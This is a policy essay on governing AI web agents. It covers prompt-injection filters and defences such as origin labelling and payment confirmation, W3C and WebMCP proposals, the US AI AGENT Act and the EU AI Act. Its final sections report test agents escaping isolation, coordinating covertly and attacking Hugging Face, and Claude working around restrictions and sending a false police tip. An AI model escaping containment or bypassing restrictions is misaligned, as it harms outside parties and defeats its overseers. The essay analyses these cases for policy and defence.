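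A small detector that the researchers trained did better, with false alarms on 1.35–7.40% of pages, depending on the format it read them in. It cost about $0.18 per thousand pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading models. The comparison favours the small detector because it was trained on pages from the same collection. Several of the researchers work for Perplexity, which has an interest in cheap filters.

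Recognising an attack doesn't stop a model from obeying it. In about 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model flagged the page as an attack when asked to classify it separately. Filters make attacks rarer, but an agent that can read email or spend money also needs limits that still hold when an attack succeeds.

### Four protections and how to test them

Browser makers already share a public set of automated tests that check whether browsers follow web standards. A rule for agents will be easier to enforce across products if someone can write a similar test for it.

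**Separating trusted from untrusted text** means the agent's software labels the traveller's request as an instruction and everything from web pages as information. The model still reads both as text, so it may ignore the label. In a stricter design, one model plans the task from the traveller's request alone, and only a second model, which can't act, reads the page. This is safer but clumsier, because the right next step often depends on the page's content.

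A test suite could check that the labels are present, but it could only measure how often a model follows them. Agent makers could also train their models on any published list of attacks. A useful test would therefore need an independent laboratory that kept inventing new attacks, which ordinary tests of browser features don't require.

**Limiting which sites an agent may combine** is easier to test. Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, which labels everything the agent reads with its origin. If the agent uses the railcard number in a message, the message gets the webmail site's label. When the agent tries to post the message on the forum, SOPGuard compares the labels, stops the agent and asks the user. With SOPGuard, violations in BrowserOS fell to zero. The agent took 2–6% longer but did not complete noticeably fewer tasks.

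To test this in any product, an examiner could put a unique code on one site and check whether it appeared on another without the user's approval. The zero depends on the user, though, because someone who approves every warning will still leak the data. Useful errands also often involve several sites. Booking the train may involve the traveller's calendar, email and bank, and a strict comparison of origins would interrupt the traveller at each step. A standard would need to let the traveller approve some combinations in advance, such as "use my calendar on this ticket site".

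**Asking before payment or disclosure** is the most familiar of the four. The browser should write the question, using the price and seller's name from the order it is about to send. If the model wrote it, a hijacked agent could describe a £90 ticket as a £54 one. An examiner could set up a trial shop and check whether each agent stopped at the payment button and showed the right amount. The standard would first have to define a payment, which is fairly easy, and a disclosure, which is harder because almost every form sends some information about the user.

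**Keeping a record** is also easy to test. The examiner runs a set task on a trial site and compares the agent's log with what the site's server received. The log helps the traveller, the seller and the bank work out what happened after a bad purchase, though it doesn't prevent one. It also contains a detailed history of the traveller's browsing, so the standard would need to specify who may read it and when to delete it.

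| Protection | What a shared test could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separating text | How often a new set of attacks works | Attacks that the examiners didn't think of |
| Limiting combinations of sites | Whether marked data crosses sites without approval | Approvals that users give without reading |
| Asking the user | Whether the agent stops and shows the right details | Whether the user understood them |
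| Keeping a record | Whether the log matches the site's own | What happens to the log afterwards |

Three of these tests would suit an ordinary standard. The first, for resistance to injection, would not, although most of the attacks rely on injection. The W3C would do better to standardise limits that still hold when an injection succeeds, and to leave injection resistance to ongoing external testing.

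### What the W3C has proposed

Le Hegaret's paper of 20 October 2026 is the W3C staff's most detailed plan so far. It is a non-binding discussion paper from the strategy team, not a standard. KIberblick reports that the paper's main proposal is an Agentic Web Working Group, which would deal with agents' security, privacy and identity, and with how new tools for agents fit into existing web pages.

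The paper also proposes nine principles. People should give real consent before an agent does anything with serious consequences. They should be able to see what it did, undo it where possible and withdraw its authority. For payments, the paper calls for spending limits, permissions the user can revoke, clear receipts and a way to complain. It also warns of confirmation fatigue, in which people who must click "OK" at every step stop reading.

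Other proposals cover details that could turn into testable rules:

- Forms should give fields a stable meaning, allow a check before submission and not fill in sensitive data silently.
- Privacy reviews should cover an agent's memory, its logs and the data it moves between sites. One idea is a private mode in which the agent remembers nothing.
- The W3C's Security Interest Group should describe the likely attacks on agents, so that designers know what they have to defend against.
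- Site owners shouldn't put instructions for agents into labels meant for blind users.

The last of these matters because many agents navigate a page using its accessibility tree, a simplified description that browsers build for screen readers. Flanagan (2026), in *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web*, writes that businesses' efforts to suit agents could help accessibility, harm it or make little difference, and that nobody yet knows which. A site might label its buttons more clearly, which would also help blind customers. Or it might fill the labels with sales talk or commands aimed at agents, which blind customers would have to listen to.

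Le Hegaret's colleagues were to present the paper on 29 October to the Web & AI Interest Group at the W3C's annual meeting in Dublin. Under its charter (W3C, 2025), that group can publish reports but doesn't develop formal standards, so the proposals need a working group to take them further. A year earlier, Liebel (2025) had passed on a request from the W3C's Technical Architecture Group to make agent security an explicit part of the interest group's work.

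The reception seems to have been friendly. De Vries, who sits on the W3C's Advisory Board, reported that "broad consensus" emerged for the new working group. A draft charter existed by mid-November, and Flanagan notes that it names two accessibility groups for the new group to coordinate with. About 30 people attended a smaller workshop on AI and society, where they discussed, among other things, who was missing from the conversation (W3C, 2026).

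Agreeing to start a group is only a small step, though. The Do Not Track group also began with broad support, but its members fell out when they had to decide what companies must stop doing. The Agentic Web group will face a similar argument when it decides which actions an agent may never take without asking.

### Duties without a way to enforce them

*User Agents*, the note by Yasskin and Capadisli, starts from what software owes the person using it. A summary that Capadisli wrote for the W3C blog in November explains the three duties:

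- **Protection** means that opening a page doesn't by itself let the page change the user's computer, and that sites receive only the data the user would want them to have.
- **Honesty** means that when the software acts for the user, it clearly explains what it is doing and what will follow.
- **Loyalty** means that it puts the user's interests above its maker's and everyone else's, and doesn't obstruct a user who wants to switch to another product.

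All three apply to the traveller's agent. Protection means it must not leak the railcard number, and honesty means it must ask a clear question before paying. Loyalty would forbid it to choose a £58 ticket over a £54 one because the seller pays the agent's maker a commission.

The note also covers products that mix their own content with web content, as AI assistants do. Normally these duties apply only to the part of the product that browses outside content. But if the product doesn't clearly show which content comes from outside, it should follow them for its own content too. For example, if an assistant displays a ticket offer in its chat window without showing whose offer it is, the duty of loyalty to the traveller would apply throughout the conversation.

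The text is an unendorsed Group Note, so it binds nobody. Yasskin and Capadisli expect other standards to put its duties into practice, much as browsers' permission prompts already do, and don't intend the duties to stand alone as requirements. A court or regulator could still cite the note as evidence of what careful developers think an agent owes its user.

An examiner could test much of the first two duties with the trial sites described above. Loyalty is harder to test because a single expensive choice might just be a mistake. Someone would have to compare hundreds of an agent's choices with its maker's commercial deals, which outsiders rarely see.

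### WebMCP and Apple's objection

Some companies aren't waiting for the working group. Engineers at Microsoft and Google published the first description of WebMCP in August 2025, according to PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum. An agent normally has to work out from a screenshot or the page's code which box takes the date and which button starts the search. With WebMCP, the site offers the search as a ready-made tool. *WebMCP*, an unofficial guide, describes four steps, which would look like this for the train:

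1. The seller's page registers a tool called "search trains", with a description in plain language and a list of the details it needs.
2. The agent asks the browser which tools the page offers.
3. The agent asks to use the tool with the values "Leeds", "London" and "Friday".
4. The browser runs the seller's own code in the traveller's logged-in session, while the traveller watches.

Weiss (2026) argues for WebMCP in *Why WebMCP matters*. He worked on the WebMCP tools for online shops that use Shopify. He wants agents to work inside a browser so the user can take over at any moment, but he found agents that click through pages slow and awkward. WebMCP makes them faster and cheaper, and OpenAI and Cloudflare also support it.

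WebMCP doesn't prevent prompt injection. Montti (2026), in *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, reports that Google says in its own guidance that attackers can manipulate agents through WebMCP tools. Manic (2026), in *The WebMCP Tools You Expose To Agents Can Be Used To Hijack*, points out that even an honest site's tool may return comments written by its users, and that an agent can't tell instructions in a comment from the site's own. However, a tool named "buy ticket" with a stated price would make clear exactly when the browser should ask for confirmation.

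Apple formally opposed WebMCP in June 2026. In *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, Grigsby (2026) quotes the explanation by Mike Wyrzykowski of the Safari team. Wyrzykowski argues that if an agent finds a page hard to use, the page's ordinary code is poor, and that better code would also help people who use screen readers. He regards an agent as a kind of assistive technology and thinks "the site should not single it out for different treatment". Gustafson shares these concerns in *WebMCP Should Prioritize People over Agents* and had raised similar ones in April.

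Apple is right about the danger of a separate layer for agents. A site could offer the agent one price through a tool and show people another, and the traveller would be less likely to notice. But a ticket seller sometimes has good reason to treat agents differently, such as keeping resellers' bots away from cheap seats. Better page code also wouldn't make an agent much faster at a long booking process. A reasonable compromise would be to allow a tool only if the page also offers people the same action on the same terms.

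WebMCP is still a community group's draft and is not on the W3C's standards track. Nabors (2026) reports in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* that the group decided only in May to start wide review by the W3C's architecture, privacy and security groups. Microsoft helped write the draft but put WebMCP behind an optional setting in its Edge browser. In practice, each browser maker decides whether its users get WebMCP.

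### Who decides about the Model Context Protocol

The similarly named Model Context Protocol (MCP) works without a web page. A company runs a separate server that an agent contacts directly, so the ticket seller could sell tickets to agents that never open its site. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Designing Websites for People and AI Agents with WebMCP* advises sites to use WebMCP and MCP together.

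Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and gave it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in December 2025. The foundation's governing board decides how to spend its members' fees and which projects to admit, but it doesn't control the protocol's text. At the time of the transfer, a small group of core maintainers controlled the text and could overrule other maintainers by majority vote. The lead maintainers could veto any decision. Maintainers served as individuals, so no company had a reserved seat, but several worked for AI companies. Working groups prepare the details, and MCP's *Agents Charter* assigns one of them to decide which gaps, such as those in delegation, the protocol needs to fill.

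| Text | Standing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Le Hegaret's paper | Discussion paper | W3C staff |
| *User Agents* | Group Note without W3C endorsement | The Technical Architecture Group, elected by W3C members |
| WebMCP | Community group draft, in browser trials | The group for the text, each browser maker for its own product |
| MCP | Published protocol, already in use | The project's maintainers |

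Travellers and small ticket sellers don't have a vote in any of these. They can comment on all four, but the companies that build agents can also decide what to release.

### Whether rules would come too early

The case for waiting is that nobody knows yet how agents will use the web. Le Hegaret recalls that a year ago people commonly expected agents to bypass browsers and use MCP servers and similar connections. He now thinks such servers will probably never be as common as websites. A standard written in 2025 might have been based on the wrong design. WebMCP has changed several times this year, and in March its designers removed two commands that developers had only just learned. The Agentic AI Foundation urges developers to test WebMCP "while the design is open", which is good advice because trials expose problems that a committee would miss.

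A design becomes harder to change as people come to depend on it. The IETF adopted Netscape's cookies largely because they were already in use, and then couldn't get browser makers to change the default that allowed tracking. Shopify's tools could give WebMCP the same kind of head start.

Trials and competition between products will also improve WebMCP tools more reliably than safeguards. When a tool doesn't work, the shop loses sales, so somebody fixes the tool. But if an agent pays without first asking the user, the sale goes through faster, and neither the shop nor the agent's maker has an immediate reason to complain.

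That suggests writing the two kinds of rule at different times. The format of a tool can wait until developers have tried several versions. A rule that an agent must ask before it spends money or moves private data to another site doesn't depend on the format. If the W3C had adopted such a rule in 2025, none of the changes to WebMCP since then would have required rewriting it.

The hard part of such a rule is deciding how often the agent should ask for confirmation. Too many requests cause confirmation fatigue, and too few leave the traveller exposed. Companies with agents on the market can measure how often people reject a request and how often they approve one within a second, too quickly to have read it. If the companies shared those figures with the new working group, it could use them to decide when an agent must ask.

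## Governments: technical standards, access laws and enforcement

A government can help companies agree on voluntary standards, write duties into law, or punish harm after it happens. The United States has started work on voluntary standards through NIST. A Senate bill would require the largest websites to admit agents and require agents to be loyal to their users. The EU already has an AI law, but it contains little about web agents and relies on technical standards that are late. Officials turned to punishment after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers in July 2026.

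### NIST starts by asking for advice

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and gave the work to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The initiative aims to let people adopt agents with confidence, and to ensure that agents act securely for their users and "interoperate smoothly across the digital landscape" (NIST, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). It also aims to cement American dominance in AI, which may discourage other countries from adopting the results.

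The work has three parts, none of which produces rules that agent makers must follow. First, NIST holds meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and publishes voluntary guidelines for industry to build on. Second, it looks for obstacles to compatible protocols, while the National Science Foundation funds security work on open-source ones. Third, NIST researches how agents can prove their identity and how to test their security.

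NIST began by requesting information on agent security, due by 9 March, and comments on a paper about agents' identity and authorisation, due by 2 April. It also planned listening sessions for particular industries. More than 930 organisations and individuals answered the request for information, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

BSA, a trade group for software companies, told NIST that agents pose four unusual risks:

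- They take actions in the real world, so somebody has to oversee them.
- They switch between tools, which makes a fixed security policy hard to enforce.
- They retain information, so an attacker who plants false data can influence them later.
- They don't always behave the same way twice, so controls based on fixed rules are less reliable.

BSA wanted research on verifying agents' identities and on cryptographic records of what each agent may do. TechNet asked for identification methods that work across companies, so that newcomers aren't locked out. Two banking associations wanted reference material on secure dealings between a bank's agent and the other party. The OpenID Foundation also made its case for transaction tokens in a response to NIST.

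The trade groups mostly agreed that NIST should not be strict. The banks asked for "voluntary and technology-agnostic" guidance, and TechNet warned that rigid mandates could lock in security methods before anyone had found the best ones. TechNet cited aviation as a model because its regulators set the required outcome and leave the design to manufacturers. That example supports flexible rules but does little to support voluntary ones, since an airliner that misses the required outcome can't legally carry passengers.

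NIST seems not to have recommended a common way for agents and websites to interact by July. That month, TechNet asked the Commerce Department for a NIST workshop on the subject, and the new Senate bill would give NIST 180 days to find suitable protocols.

NIST's process is easier to join than the Do Not Track group was, because anyone could comment without paying a fee or spending years on conference calls. But commenters don't make the decisions, and a voluntary guideline can meet only the first of the four conditions, an agreed text. Global Privacy Control spread after California's law gave websites a reason to obey it.

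### The AI AGENT Act and the sites it covers

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, wants a law of that kind for agents. He released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. It grew out of his 2019 ACCESS Act, which would let people appoint an outside service to manage their social media settings, according to his office's *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation* (2026).

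The introduced bill, S. 5051, appears to differ little from the June draft. The official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) shows the same title, page count (25) and citations of other laws, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the same main provisions. The details below come from the draft, which Senator Mark Warner's office published as *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). Small points may have changed since then. For example, the draft put one deadline in square brackets, a sign that the number was not final.

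The bill would give users of a "large online platform" the right to appoint an agent to shop, post or change settings for them. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The bill would cover Amazon but exempt the village theatre and nearly all ticket sellers. Small sites would not have to justify every refusal, but agents would gain no new rights on most of the web.

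The definition also includes AI services. A popular chatbot could therefore have to admit rival companies' agents, just as Amazon would.

### Registration and duties to users

An agent's maker would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a platform's interface. The FTC could let makers vouch for themselves at first. It or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft is unclear about whether the agent could start work in the meantime, and a six-month wait could put a small company out of business. People who run an agent only for themselves also count as providers, so the student with her own agent would have to register.

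In *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, Senator Mark Warner's office says registration is meant to keep out malicious software that poses as a helpful agent. It gives the example of the personality-quiz app that collected Facebook users' data for Cambridge Analytica.

A certified agent would be presumed to comply with its duties. A certification body couldn't get most of its income from one agent maker or platform, but it could get all of it from the industry. Sites certified by TRUSTe had faulty P3P policies as often as other sites did, which is a reason for caution about certification.

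Registered agents would owe their users several duties:

- They must protect the user's data, use it only for the task, and never use it for advertising, profiling or sale.
- They must not benefit themselves at the user's expense, cause foreseeable harm, or act against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations.
- They must take the care that a prudent person would take.
- They must keep real-time records of what they do and show them to the user on request.
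- They must not pass their authority to another company's agent unless the user specifically agrees, and the second agent then owes the same duties.

No contract or consent box could remove these duties. They resemble those in the W3C's *User Agents* note, but a regulator would enforce them. An agent's maker could still earn commissions, because Warner's office accepts affiliate links as long as the agent puts the consumer first.

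The duties formally fall on the agent. Because software can't pay a fine, the draft requires the agent's maker to take reasonable measures to ensure compliance and holds the maker responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations. A traveller whose agent books the wrong Friday once could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives the traveller no right to sue.

### Equal access, refusal and appeal

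Large platforms would have to maintain an interface that agents can use on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms". An agent would get the same access as its user and no more. If Amazon let its own shopping agent use a faster interface, it would have to offer competitors an equivalent one. It also couldn't redesign the interface to shut competitors out.

A platform could still limit how many requests an agent sends and charge for more. Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. Fees would have to be proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk of serving the agent, and the agent's maker could ask the FTC to review them.

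The draft lists three grounds for refusing an agent outright: its maker hasn't registered, it repeatedly facilitates fraud or other malicious activity, or the customer has withdrawn consent. A platform could also refuse an agent that fails its privacy and security standards, which it would have to file with the FTC for publication. That kind of refusal would work like this:

1. The platform tells the agent's maker why the agent failed and sends the FTC a report, which becomes public after the removal of personal and commercially sensitive details.
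2. The maker gets 14 days to fix the problem (the number in square brackets), and the platform may keep the agent out until it does.
3. The maker can appeal to the FTC.
4. The FTC may order the platform to admit the agent if the refusal was arbitrary or the platform's own information doesn't support it.

This is close to what Pattison and colleagues wanted, since it calls for published reasons and limits refusals that protect only the platform's business. It would also give agent makers an appeal to a public body, which Entrust lacked when Chrome stopped trusting its certificates. The draft's main weakness is that it sets no deadline for the FTC's decision, and Amazon could survive a year's wait far more easily than a new agent maker could.

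The appeal also wouldn't be available for many important refusals. The law covers consumer-facing services with a huge number of customers, so it probably wouldn't cover Cloudflare's decision to block an agent from thousands of small sites.

The FTC would have two main penalties. It could remove a maker from the register, which would let every large platform turn away that maker's agents. It could also seek fines, and it would have to count each affected user as a separate violation. Makers would then face much heavier consequences for a breach than robots.txt or any other voluntary file can impose.

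### What NIST would have to find or write

The bill leaves the technical details to agencies, with short deadlines.

| Time after the law passes | Who has to act | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | Large platforms | Give agent makers documentation for their interfaces |
| 180 days | FTC | Write rules for verifying an agent's authority and telling platforms when a user withdraws it |
| 180 days | NIST | Identify open protocols, or publish model standards where none exist |
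| 1 year | FTC | Issue the full regulations |

NIST's list includes most of what current protocols lack: limited permissions, a check of the agent's identity and registration, immediate notice of cancellations, and records that others can audit. If NIST chose well, the traveller could cancel an agent's authority once and every large platform would respect the cancellation.

But the platforms would have to document their interfaces 60 days before NIST had to name any protocols. By the time NIST did, each platform might have built its own design and be reluctant to change it. The draft doesn't expressly require platforms to use the protocols NIST picks, so the FTC would have to add that requirement in its regulations. Otherwise, agent makers might have to support a different interface for every platform.

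The draft's definition of an "open protocol" also needs revision. It covers standards for how large platforms exchange data with each other, so a literal reading might exclude Web Bot Auth, which works between agents and sites.

### Is the technology ready?

Senator Mark Warner's main argument for such a law is about competition. Without it, dominant platforms could shut out other companies' agents or steer customers to their own. His office writes in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) that new companies could compete "on equal terms with the biggest tech companies" under the law. Users could also change agents without losing access to the sites they use.

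Access laws have precedents in telecoms. In 1968 the US telecoms regulator ruled that people could attach their own devices to the telephone network, and a 1996 law required phone companies to let customers keep their numbers when they switched providers. Goodman (2026), a law professor, credits these measures with more competition and innovation in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*. Connecting an agent is riskier than connecting a telephone, though, because a stranger can change what the agent does by writing a comment on a web page.

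Goodman supports the bill's aims but doubts that anyone can yet do what it requires. The bill depends on agents that understand what their users want, records of what agents did and why, a reliable way to withdraw consent, and better security than exists today. A model's explanation of its reasoning isn't dependable evidence, and when several agents work together it can be impossible to tell which one caused a bad result.

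Goodman's objection applies more to some duties than to others. The draft would require records of an agent's actions, not its reasons, and ordinary software can keep those records. Withdrawal of consent mainly requires companies to pass on and obey a message. Goodman thinks a law can come before the technology if the government has the capacity to push the technology forward, and that seems right for records and withdrawal.

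Loyalty is much harder to verify, because the FTC would have to tell a disloyal purchase from an honest mistake.

Prompt injection is the most serious problem, because the bill would require Amazon to admit agents that a determined attacker can often hijack. Davis Wright Tremaine asks how much this would increase platforms' exposure to attack. The draft allows Amazon to set a security standard for agents, but if Amazon demanded more resistance than any agent has achieved, no agent could use the right of access. If the FTC forced Amazon to accept less, Amazon's customers would bear the risk. The FTC would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the bill gives it very little guidance.

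The bill also doesn't address some questions that courts will face anyway. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive one than expected. The bill doesn't settle whether the booking binds the user, or whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the agent's maker should bear the loss. A new group of agencies would propose ways to keep agents' fraud and mistakes from harming businesses and the government, but the draft doesn't include protecting users in that task.

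According to the firm, the bill also does not address agents that control the user's own browser, because it assumes that agents will enter through a separate interface. It might therefore do little to settle a case like *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which concerns such an agent.

Goodman also has a political worry. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. An FTC that answers more directly to the White House would decide which companies' agents could use the country's largest websites. A company that lost its registration could still challenge the FTC in court.

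The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Warner introduced it without a co-sponsor, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so he will probably have to reintroduce it.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, though its duties apply in stages. It doesn't give agents a right to enter websites or give sites a new way to refuse them. Its strictest rules for AI systems depend on what a system is for. Booking train tickets isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but an agent that screens job applicants or assesses someone's credit would normally count as "high-risk", and its maker would have to manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight.

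The Act also requires makers of AI systems that deal directly with people to tell those people they are dealing with AI. This rule would cover an agent that phones the ticket seller's staff. It doesn't require an agent to identify itself to the seller's web server, though most sellers want agents to do so.

The more useful rules for web agents concern the models that run them. Companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, must assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine these models, restrict their sale and fine their makers. The Next Web reported that month that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

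For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act sets goals such as accuracy and human oversight and leaves the technical detail to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A company may use another method but must then show that it is good enough.

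The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver these standards by April 2025. They missed that date, and in October 2025 they adopted special measures to finish the main texts by the last quarter of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems, until December 2027 at the latest for most uses, partly because companies still had no standards to follow.

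Warner's bill could run into the same delay. It would give NIST about six months, and Europe's standards bodies couldn't finish in almost two years. NIST could probably meet the deadline only by choosing existing protocols, such as OAuth and Web Bot Auth, and filling the gaps later. The European standards won't help with this because they cover how companies build and manage high-risk systems, not how an agent identifies itself to a website.

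### Test agents that reached real sites

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that a swarm of autonomous agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing advanced models in a supposedly isolated environment, and they had escaped. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, more than 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them carried out the attack.

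METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. No customer had sent them, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

In October, Anthropic reported a series of smaller incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, according to Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

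Three sets of officials have responded:

- **California** sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.
- **The European Commission** had asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that it planned to open formal investigations of both, perhaps that month.
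- **In the US Senate**, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, used a hearing on 30 September to promote a planned bill that would make companies liable for attacks by their agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that this sets him against much of his party and the White House.

### Finding out whose agent it was

A site can often detect a problem without knowing who is responsible. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility, and police in Philadelphia took two months to learn where the tip had come from. In both cases, the public account depended heavily on what the developer disclosed. A less careful or less honest company might not have investigated or disclosed what happened.

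If Anthropic's software had signed everything its agents sent to outside sites, the police in Philadelphia could have traced the tip in minutes. Signatures would have helped less in the Hugging Face attack, because agents that break out of a test environment may also escape the software that signs their requests. For that kind of attack, investigators need the developer's own logs and a law that requires the developer to hand them over.

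Registration under the AI AGENT Act wouldn't have prevented either incident. Warner cited the Hugging Face attack when he presented his bills, but the agents in it weren't acting for consumers, and the Act's duties protect an agent's user. His separate Secure AI Development Act is more relevant because it would require the government to test the most advanced models before release and would set up a voluntary incident-reporting system. But the Hugging Face attack happened during a test, so a law that requires more testing also needs rules on how to contain the models being tested.

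### Which law applies

Hacking laws fit these incidents badly. The CFAA punishes intentional access, and OpenAI didn't intend its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Under the Ninth Circuit's August ruling, the agents can't be defendants either. California's claim avoids some of this difficulty by focusing on what OpenAI should have foreseen and prevented. Hawley's bill would add liability for such attacks to federal law.

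Liability has an advantage over detailed technical rules, because the government doesn't need to know the best way to contain an agent. A company that has to pay for the damage its agent causes has a reason to find out. But liability works only against a company that the victim can identify and sue. California, for example, can sue OpenAI, which is based there.

The Commission can investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, over tests they ran in the United States because they offer their models in Europe. But it regulates the sellers of models and can't order compensation for a damaged website. If an escaped agent emptied the Leeds ticket seller's stock of cheap seats, neither California's lawsuit nor a European fine would pay the seller back. The seller would have to bring its own claim, probably in a British court and against a foreign company.

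### The exemption for research

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think this exemption means the Commission has no authority over the companies' tests. The argument is strongest for OpenAI, to the extent that the agents ran on models it hadn't yet released. It is weaker for the false tip in Philadelphia, because Anthropic had been selling Claude Haiku 4.5 since October 2025.

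The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies with the law. OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside a closed environment, so on a literal reading its test may not meet this definition. A company that deliberately tests an agent on real websites could therefore face stricter rules than one whose agent escapes and attacks such sites.

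Legislators can't have wanted that result. It makes sense to exempt research, because developers need to try dangerous things in private to find faults before release, and a heavy duty to report every failed experiment would discourage them from looking. Those reasons no longer apply once an agent affects somebody else's computer. A website's owner suffers the same damage whether the agent is a finished product or an experiment, so the exemption should end when the agent reaches a system whose owner hasn't agreed to take part.
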